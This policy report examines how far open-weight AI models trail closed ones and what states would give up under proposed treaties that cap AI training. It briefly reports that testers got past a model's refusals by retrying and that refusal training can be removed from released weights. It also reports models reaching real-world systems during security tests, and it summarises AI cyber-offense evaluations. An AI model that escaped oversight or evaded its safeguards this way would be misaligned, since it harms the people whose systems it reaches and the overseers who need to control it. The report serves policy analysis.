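# What states would give up under an AI agreement once near-frontier models are public

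## How close are public AI models to the best ones, and what is left to restrain?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit how states develop the technology, as arms control treaties limit weapons. Several drafts exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published the most detailed one in November 2025. Such drafts aim to stop or slow the building of AI systems more capable than current ones, because their supporters consider those more capable systems too dangerous to build for now.

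Several companies, most of them Chinese, publish AI models for anyone to download, and the best of these public models trail the best private ones by a matter of months. No treaty can recall them, because they are files, whereas arms control usually concerns objects, such as missiles or enriched uranium, that inspectors can count and a state can destroy. What a state would give up by signing therefore depends on how good the public models already are and how far ahead the private ones are.

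### Weights, and why nobody can withdraw them

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, copy it and change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. These are called closed models. A model whose developer publishes the weights is called an open-weight model.

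The leading open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download all 2.8 trillion of its parameters from its page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. At one byte per parameter, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. Running the model takes far more hardware, and people who lack it have to use weaker models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model that runs on one server ten points below the top of a common index of test results, and the best that runs on one chip 23 points below. Mozilla also examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data, so someone who downloads a model doesn't get all the information needed to build a better one.

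*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. The maker of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses these options, because copies sit on private machines that nobody monitors. Those copies would keep working even if a government ordered a website to delete the files the next morning. Anyone with the weights can also often easily reverse the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's test tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

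Publication also has benefits. AISI points out that users of an open-weight model can keep their data to themselves, and that no provider can alter or discontinue a model they depend on. A state wary of foreign suppliers has reason to value both.

### Where a model's capability comes from

Pre-training is the first, general stage of training, which uses very large datasets. Post-training is any later training of the same model. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers measure the size of both stages by the number of arithmetic steps performed, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

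Inference means running the finished model without changing its weights. It can still add capability, because a model that works through more intermediate steps before answering tends to answer better. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools and a memory, or lets several copies work together.

Most progress in AI models used to come from pre-training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that gains increasingly come from further training afterwards and from using more computing power at inference, though larger initial training runs still help. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), for example, that model has the same base as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3 95 days behind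 the best closed models at its release, and K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Although closed models were improving too, Moonshot narrowed the gap by a month, largely through post-training.

Heavy inference costs money each time. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (short fragments of text) on one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. Such an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

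The effect of scaffolding, the software built around a model, is harder to measure. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests but did not give users a better experience, which they attribute to Anthropic's scaffolding. Scaffolding and extra inference work on downloaded models as well as closed ones, so a public model can keep getting more useful after its release.

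### Measuring the gap

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale on which models rank higher for doing better on harder tests. The statistical methods come from educational testing, where Epoch AI says they are used to compare students who took different exams.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times the gap disappeared, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for some weeks until OpenAI released o1-mini.

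The estimate of May 2026 was slightly larger, at four months, or 8 ECI points. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of recalculations on resampled data. If Epoch had required a strictly higher score, the same data would have given six months.

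The gap is wider for cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The estimate uses a separate version of the index, from Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which includes security tests that the general version lacks. In July, AISI's own tests had shown a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, describes strong abilities in GLM-5.3 of a kind that Anthropic had first announced in one of its own models five months earlier.

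The newest general measurement, Raschka's from 3 December 2026, uses a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Six months before that measurement, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) had extended the trend line of a related index and projected a gap of zero for the same date.

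The gap between public models and the best ones widens and narrows in cycles, so a straight line fits its history badly. Cloutier and colleagues describe how one laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then the others catch up by working out what it did, partly by training on its outputs. By their count, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model that reasoned at length before answering, and about five to six months to match the first strong agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer. Any single estimate of the gap therefore depends on when in the cycle it is made. Mozilla found a gap of 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026, while Epoch's average for the spring was 8.

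### Why the figures can mislead

These estimates all compare released models, but the best models are often unreleased. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before the public could use it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. For Anthropic's Mythos, which they assume finished training in mid-February 2026, they count 114 days to the release of Claude Fable. If those 114 days were added to Raschka's 93, the best private models would be nearly seven months ahead of the best public weights. This rough sum probably overstates the gap, because Moonshot also has its models for some time before it publishes them. Still, a government with access to a leading laboratory's internal models has a longer lead than the published figures indicate.

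The choice of tests matters at least as much, because a model can lead at one skill and trail at another. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the building of web pages and interfaces. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the same model significantly below the frontier at cyber tasks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

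Averaging over many tests reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a lag twice as long as Epoch's from almost the same weeks, though CAISI tested one model and Epoch took the best open-weight model of each day. Public tests are also biased in favor of open-weight models, which tend to do worse on private ones. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. For general capability, the published lag of three or four months is therefore better read as a lower bound.

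The lag is also easy to confuse with the distance from the current best model. The lag is the time since a closed model first did what the best public model does now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The lag can be short while the distance is large if the best closed models have just jumped ahead, and it doesn't predict when public models will make the same jump. AISI says its own figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the leaps that closed models made in April 2026. The lag also grows by a day for each day without a new open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 between 4 November and 3 December while its weights stayed the same.

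Distance has its own weakness because index points are not equal steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Raschka's 31 points between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model cannot be converted into military or economic advantage. Neither measure shows which dangerous abilities fall inside the gap, or how much keeping its lead would be worth to a state.

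### What a state can still promise

Suppose a state promised that its armed forces would not use any model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could not show that it was keeping the promise, since the weights fit on a disk, and every rival and private group would still have the model. The state would lose a useful capability and make almost nobody safer. The same is true of other promises to give up capabilities that are already public, and the level of public capability rises every few months as long as companies keep publishing their models.

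Models that do not exist yet are another matter, because building them takes things a state can still withhold. Three kinds of restraint remain:

- A training-run cap is a limit on the FLOP that anyone may spend on training one model.
- A holdings limit is a limit on how many AI chips a state or an operator may own, or may connect in one cluster.
- A research ban is a promise not to look for methods that would produce more capable models from the same computing power.

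The cap is the most direct of them, but a state with a large stock of chips could break it quickly. Limiting how many chips a state holds lengthens its breakout time, which is the time from deciding to break the agreement to reaching the capability it had forgone. It also reduces how many copies of any model the state can run at once, including models that are already public.

The case for a research ban rests on how fast methods improve. In the data behind its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI puts the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores almost the same on the ECI but took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 86 times less. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and Moonshot may have reduced the computing it needed by learning from stronger models. Even if the Grok figure were ten times too high, Moonshot would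 have needed roughly a ninth of the computing to reach the same level half a year later. At that rate of improvement, a cap fixed in FLOP would permit more capable models every year unless the states also restrained the research or kept lowering the cap.

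## What would the draft agreements actually forbid, and what would they leave alone?

MIRI's draft agreement combines a training-run cap, limits on chips and a research ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set it out as fifteen articles with a commentary. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until researchers can build such systems safely, which could take decades. They describe their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

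The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, so each country would hold a veto. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

### What signatories would have to stop

A signatory would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP on its territory and carry out none itself. The limit for post-training would be 10²³ FLOP. Any training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training, so a company could not resume pre-training an old model under the higher limit.

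Before a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom could refuse. The rule would apply in every member state, so a laboratory in Paris would need American and Chinese consent for a run that takes about a week on 16 H100 chips.

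Another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would spread this power more widely. It is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has the same thresholds, but a council of fifteen states would decide most matters by majority. A run would count as approved if the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to bring them into declared facilities. MIRI's *Summary* compares this much hardware to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Owners would keep their chips and could use them under continuous monitoring, but would have to switch them off if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing. Chip factories could keep working only if inspectors could track their output, and the council could limit how many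 AI chips they made each year. Signatories would also ban or supervise research into better training methods for general-purpose models and into better AI chips.

Member states would also accept enforcement on their own territory. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year. A member with credible evidence that another state was working toward superintelligence could respond with sanctions, cyber sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a measured strike as an act of aggression.

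### What they would keep

Every model that exists when the agreement takes effect would stay legal, however much training it took. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. They think states could still prevent large modifications to the ones with published weights.

Closed models would also stay legal, although a government could actually withdraw those. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, as a precedent for a cap below the existing level. That treaty named the ships each navy had to scrap, but the MIRI draft would not require anyone to scrap a model. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling access to their current models and could use unreleased ones for anything except restricted research. None of the fifteen articles forbids a company from publishing the weights of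 a model it already has.

Developers would therefore have a reason to finish large models before the agreement took effect. A model finished the day before would remain legal, but developers would have to abandon any large model still in training.

The draft sets no limit on inference, so members could run existing models as much as their chips allowed. Inspectors might slow the connections between chips to hinder training, which needs much more bandwidth than inference. The draft is less clear about scaffolding, the software built around a model. Its definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and anything else that leaves a model's weights unchanged, but the commentary extends the research ban to better algorithms for inference. A state that wanted to build better scaffolding for a public model would have to ask the technical body whether the work was allowed.

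Scher and colleagues would permit existing models to run because they judged, in August 2025, that running those models would do little to advance the creation of superintelligence. They say that once a model is dangerous to use, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive monitoring. The later an agreement starts, the less safely states can assume that existing models need no such control.

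Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no report. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The technical body could let projects in fields such as self-driving cars exceed the cap under supervision.

### Why the cap is lower than models already published

When MIRI proposed its cap, anyone could already download models trained with more compute than the cap allows. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four and five times the cap. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is right, xAI trained that model with about 500 times the compute the cap allows. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

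MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but developers find that out only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. They can estimate a training run's FLOP before it begins, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the estimate. FLOP is a rough measure of capability, because data and methods matter too.

Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. MIRI acknowledges it is betting that 10²⁴ is too few with the methods that exist when the agreement starts. It expects the dangerous level to be above the current frontier but doesn't know how far, so it would keep new models below the frontier as a precaution. A signatory would therefore give up an unknown number of improvements that are probably harmless. MIRI thinks this is worthwhile because setting the cap too high could end in extinction, but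 a government that considers extinction very unlikely would mainly see the lost benefits.

The expected delay before an agreement is another reason for a low cap. MIRI imagined that its draft would take effect one or two years after publication, and it cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after one year what initially took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and after two years what initially took 9 × 10²⁴. The training compute for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lies between those two figures. A state that stayed under the cap could then train models roughly as capable as those it could have downloaded in 2025. MIRI adds that newer data suggest much faster progress, which would make the same cap more permissive.

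The threshold for permission fits the 16-chip rule. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists would therefore not exceed the lower threshold by accident, and someone with a small undeclared cluster would need an implausibly long run to exceed the cap. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not monitor clusters of that size reliably. It gives no comparable calculation for the 10²³ limit on post-training.

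### Other designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest is in Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban development above its limit.

Some proposals would assign large training runs to a shared laboratory. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil recommend a multinational consortium, which, according to Scholefield and colleagues, would develop the models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A draft by Tolga Bilge would reserve runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Member states could still benefit from better models, but would lose the chance to have one their rivals lack.

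Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, would require less. Training a model above its compute threshold would trigger audits rather than a ban. Governments' AI safety institutes would set the threshold. They would examine each model above it during training, with access to its inner workings, and check the developer's security and management. States would have to pause the training only if the institutes found the risk unacceptable.

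Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they prescribe a pause if the institutes determine that it does. They do not say what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. That could be common, because researchers do not yet know how to design tests that would show a model is safe. Miotti and Wasil would resolve this by requiring developers to supply positive evidence of safety. MIRI objects more fundamentally that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a pause that waits for evidence may come too late. But a state that doubts the danger could sign the conditional treaty and give up little unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk.

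*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, seeks to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. The fixed term makes it lighter than MIRI's proposal, but its rules are not clearly lighter. Regulators would license developers and could shut down training runs, and AIs would not be allowed to improve other AIs. *A Narrow Path* limits this last rule to AIs that result from mathematical optimization, so that it doesn't cover software that people write themselves. A reader replied that nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, result from such optimization. If so, the rule would stop developers from using even today's public models to build better ones, which a cap in FLOP alone would not do.

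Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap on training and a limit on how fast a system may compute when it runs, so it restricts the inference that MIRI leaves free. Its appendix also counts more computing toward training than MIRI does. It includes the computing used to produce the training data and, if another AI produced those data, the computing that went into that AI. A model trained on a stronger model's answers would therefore have the stronger model's total added to its own. This rule would restrict developers who catch up by learning from closed models much more than MIRI's would.

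| Design | Forbidden | Allowed under supervision | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training above 10²³, some research | Runs above 10²² FLOP, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, chip production | Smaller runs and clusters, use of existing models, research on specific applications |
| Bilge's draft | Training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Runs above 10²³ FLOP, in a joint laboratory only | Smaller runs |
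| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Further development of models judged an unacceptable risk | Development above a threshold still to be set | Development below it |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence for 20 years, AIs that improve other AIs | Work by licensed developers | Most ordinary software |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above a cap, inference above a set speed | Runs above a lower threshold, subject to safety standards | Smaller runs |

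States could also approach the MIRI draft in stages. Scher and colleagues outline a path in which the United States and China first declare some of their chips and promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate a cap only after that. In the early stages they would give up some secrecy but would not have to limit training.

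### What three states would lose

Suppose the MIRI draft took effect now, with public and private models as they stand in December 2026.

A state with frontier developers, such as the United States, would have to give up training successors to its best models. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so American companies could no longer use their largest data centers for the training they were built for. They could still serve existing models to customers, with both Chinese and American inspectors monitoring them.

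The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would at first largely preserve the American lead in AI, because companies would keep their finished models, including unreleased ones, and foreign competitors could not train larger models to overtake them. Scher and colleagues still list the lead among the things the agreement would give away. The United States would lose the ability to extend it, or to rebuild it if others found a way to catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

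The United States would give up much less under the conditional treaty. Leading US developers already voluntarily let government institutes test some of their models. They would lose the right to refuse a test or to carry on after a bad result.

China, whose open-weight developers are close to the frontier, would have to stop training larger models while it was still behind. Any further training of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to fit within 10²³ FLOP, which would restrict the method Moonshot used to narrow the gap. Chinese companies could still publish the models they had finished.

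The hardware rules would also restrict China more than the United States. The research ban would cover work on better AI chips and ways of making them while China's chip industry is still developing. Buying foreign chip-making equipment would require the whole council's consent, so the United States could veto it. China would have to declare chips it obtained in breach of American export controls. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into the country.

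In return, China would get an American halt, a veto equal to Washington's and a presumption that the technical body would approve its purchases of finished AI chips. Under the conditional treaty, its developers could keep trying to catch up but could not publish any weights before the audits. As of early 2025, China had no official national safety institute to do the audits, though five Chinese institutions shared similar work.

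A state that only adapts public models could keep Kimi K3.1 Pro and every other model it had downloaded. It could also train its own modest model for about a million dollars, if both inspectors agreed. It would mainly lose independence. With a national cluster of 100 H100-equivalents, it could adapt a public model for about 28 hours before it reached 10²² FLOP and needed American and Chinese permission. After about 12 days it would reach the limit on post-training. For any run that needed permission, it would also have to let the technical body's staff see the training data under supervision, even if the data included medical or military records.

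It would also lose its free supply of better models from foreign companies and have no vote on the council. Under the conditional treaty, new models would keep arriving, except any that an institute stopped.

A state could refuse to sign, but members would then normally deny it AI chips and the equipment to make them. It could still rent monitored chips in member states, unless the members decided to forbid that too.

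## Which dangers would a halt to frontier training still reduce?

Giving up larger training runs makes sense for a state only if it reduces some danger. Now that near-frontier models sit on private computers, the dangers fall into three groups:

- Existing dangers come from models that anyone can already download. Examples are automated attacks on poorly defended networks and help with some kinds of dangerous biology.
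- Dangers from stronger models would arise only from systems more capable than today's public ones. They include attacks on well-defended targets, AI that automates AI research, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them.
- Dangers of wide access grow with the number of people who have a capability. Hospitals have more to fear from a hacking tool that every extortion gang can use than from one that only two governments have.

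A halt to frontier training could prevent the dangers from stronger models, but it would not reduce existing dangers. It would reduce the dangers of wide access only if it also kept public models from improving.

The MIRI draft's case for a halt rests mainly on loss of control. Scher and colleagues also list mass unemployment, weakened nuclear deterrence, terrorism and police-state surveillance, but they think humanity would probably survive those. They add that governments unconcerned about loss of control may want a halt for the other reasons. Such a government should first check how much of its worry is about existing models. For example, a police state can already use public models to sort through intercepted messages, and a training cap would not stop that.

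Mild versions of loss of control have already happened. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords. People could still stop these models, unlike the ones that would pose the danger MIRI has in mind.

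### What a few months of progress can contain

Hacking shows most clearly how much more capable private models can be than public ones, because testers can build a network and see whether a model breaks in. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

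AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models broke in on every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, at 42.6 hours and $429.

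GPT-5.6 Sol was in use by July, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so about four months separated a model that always failed from one that always succeeded. Public models trail by six to seven months in hacking, so Zero Energy is probably still beyond all of them. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the best public model at hacking, scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on Z.ai's own test of building exploits (working attacks on a software flaw).

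The change is this sudden partly because a long attack fails if any necessary step fails. In a 32-step attack with no retries, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 72%. Real models do retry, so these figures only illustrate how a modest gain in reliability can make a new kind of attack feasible.

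Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out limits to this result. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A second evaluator, Irregular, measured a less dramatic change on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Some targets are therefore still out of reach of the best models anyone has tested, and a halt now could keep them that way.

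### What public models can already do

Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Attackers can use the code to work out which flaw it repairs, then attack people who don't have the update yet. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could do this alone against the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing per version.

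*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how researchers from Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026.

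A Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. In every attack, GLM-5.3 found the same unpublished flaw anew and used it to escape the browser's sandbox. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The same method failed against Google's Chrome, even after the researchers spent about $100,000. Stronger models might succeed there, so a halt may prevent attacks on Chrome.

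Criminals and spies are also using public models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributes attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use one such program, Artex. But none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and the NCSC says that standard good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

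Zero Energy followed much of that good practice, and GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in every time. If a model that strong were widely available to attackers, organizations that followed the standard advice might no longer be safe. A halt that kept public models below that level would keep ordinary security measures useful. It would not have protected Firefox users, because Mozilla had not yet released the updates they needed.

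In biology, the warning signs appeared earlier. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recounts OpenAI's tests of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory know-how, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models of the time came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and time, so Zhang argues that testers should specify the skills, money, organization and patience of the attackers they have in mind. A model could greatly help a small group with no biologist even if it adds nothing for a state weapons program.

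### Why public models tend to follow the frontier

Closed models make the work of trailing developers easier, partly because releasing a model with a new ability shows competitors that the ability is achievable. They then start looking for the method, and published papers, the product itself and staff who change employers help them find it.

The other way is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions or tasks, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves effort because the answers contain worked solutions that the weaker model might have needed many failed attempts to find. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights. The developer can buy access like any customer, or go through an intermediary if the owner refuses to sell.

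Distillation works best when the model being copied is stronger than the one being trained. If the leading developers stopped frontier training, their followers would eventually run out of better answers and new abilities to copy. A halt could therefore stop public models from improving too, some months later.

GLM-5.3 shows why the public level might keep rising instead. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says the model has the same base as its predecessor and that all its gains come from post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says Z.ai added training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model also became much better at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not aimed for, and more than doubled its predecessor's score on one test. A developer with its own tasks and a way to score them can improve a model without copying anyone.

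Still, Z.ai could already see that such abilities were possible, because Anthropic had demonstrated them in April. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox security fixes. The tasks differed too much to compare the two models directly, but GLM-5.3 was doing the same kind of work four months later.

### A halt on a timeline

Suppose a halt began on 1 January 2027 and public models kept trailing closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so public models would match its hacking ability around May or June 2027. After that, the outcome would depend on whom the halt covered.

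| Date | Only the leading closed developers stop | Every developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Public models keep improving | Public models stay near the level of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| May to June 2027 | Public models reach GPT-6.2 Astra's level in hacking | Public models remain below that level |
| Late 2027 onward | Followers have no stronger model to copy and depend on their own research | Better software around the models, and small permitted training runs, add some capability |

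If only the leaders stopped, the public danger from hacking would rise for the first half year as it would without a halt, because followers would be copying models that already exist. The benefit would start in the summer of 2027, when public models would otherwise have begun to surpass GPT-6.2 Astra. If every developer stopped, the benefit would start immediately. The MIRI draft would stop every developer. Its limit on post-training would apply to Z.ai and Moonshot as well as OpenAI, and would prevent the two followers from distilling GPT-6.2 Astra on a large scale.

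The public level could reach the frontier sooner than this timeline suggests. That would happen immediately if someone stole and published the weights of a closed model, or if the owner released them, which the MIRI draft would allow. A leak of an unreleased model would be even more serious. The lag could also be longer or shorter than six months, as AISI's caution about the jumps of April 2026 implies.

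### Whom does withholding delay?

A common argument against restraint is that it mostly holds back the wrong people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formalizes this argument mathematically. A laboratory must decide whether to publish the weights of a model that is useful for both attack and defense. Withholding them affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign release. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, also look for substitutes but have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is public.

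Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. A group with a yearly rate λ waits 1/λ years on average. If future years are discounted at a yearly rate ρ, the group's expected discounted time with the capability is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). This quantity increases with λ, so withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

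Commey's illustrative annual rates are 0.95 for adversaries, 0.70 for defenders and 0.35 for discounting. Adversaries then wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. Under the formula, adversaries have the capability for 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90. Both would have it for 2.86 if the laboratory published at once. Publishing would therefore help defenders more, if both groups could use the model equally well.

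That condition alone does not settle whether to publish. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other route to the capability, so publication would give them nearly all of it. Adversaries may also get more out of the same model than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but publication still helps them more because the model is five times as useful to them. If defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries, publication mainly helps the adversaries.

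Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for selected defenders in 31.3%, keeping the AI model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they vary with the range of assumptions. With a wider range, keeping the AI model closed was best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as publishing with safeguards.

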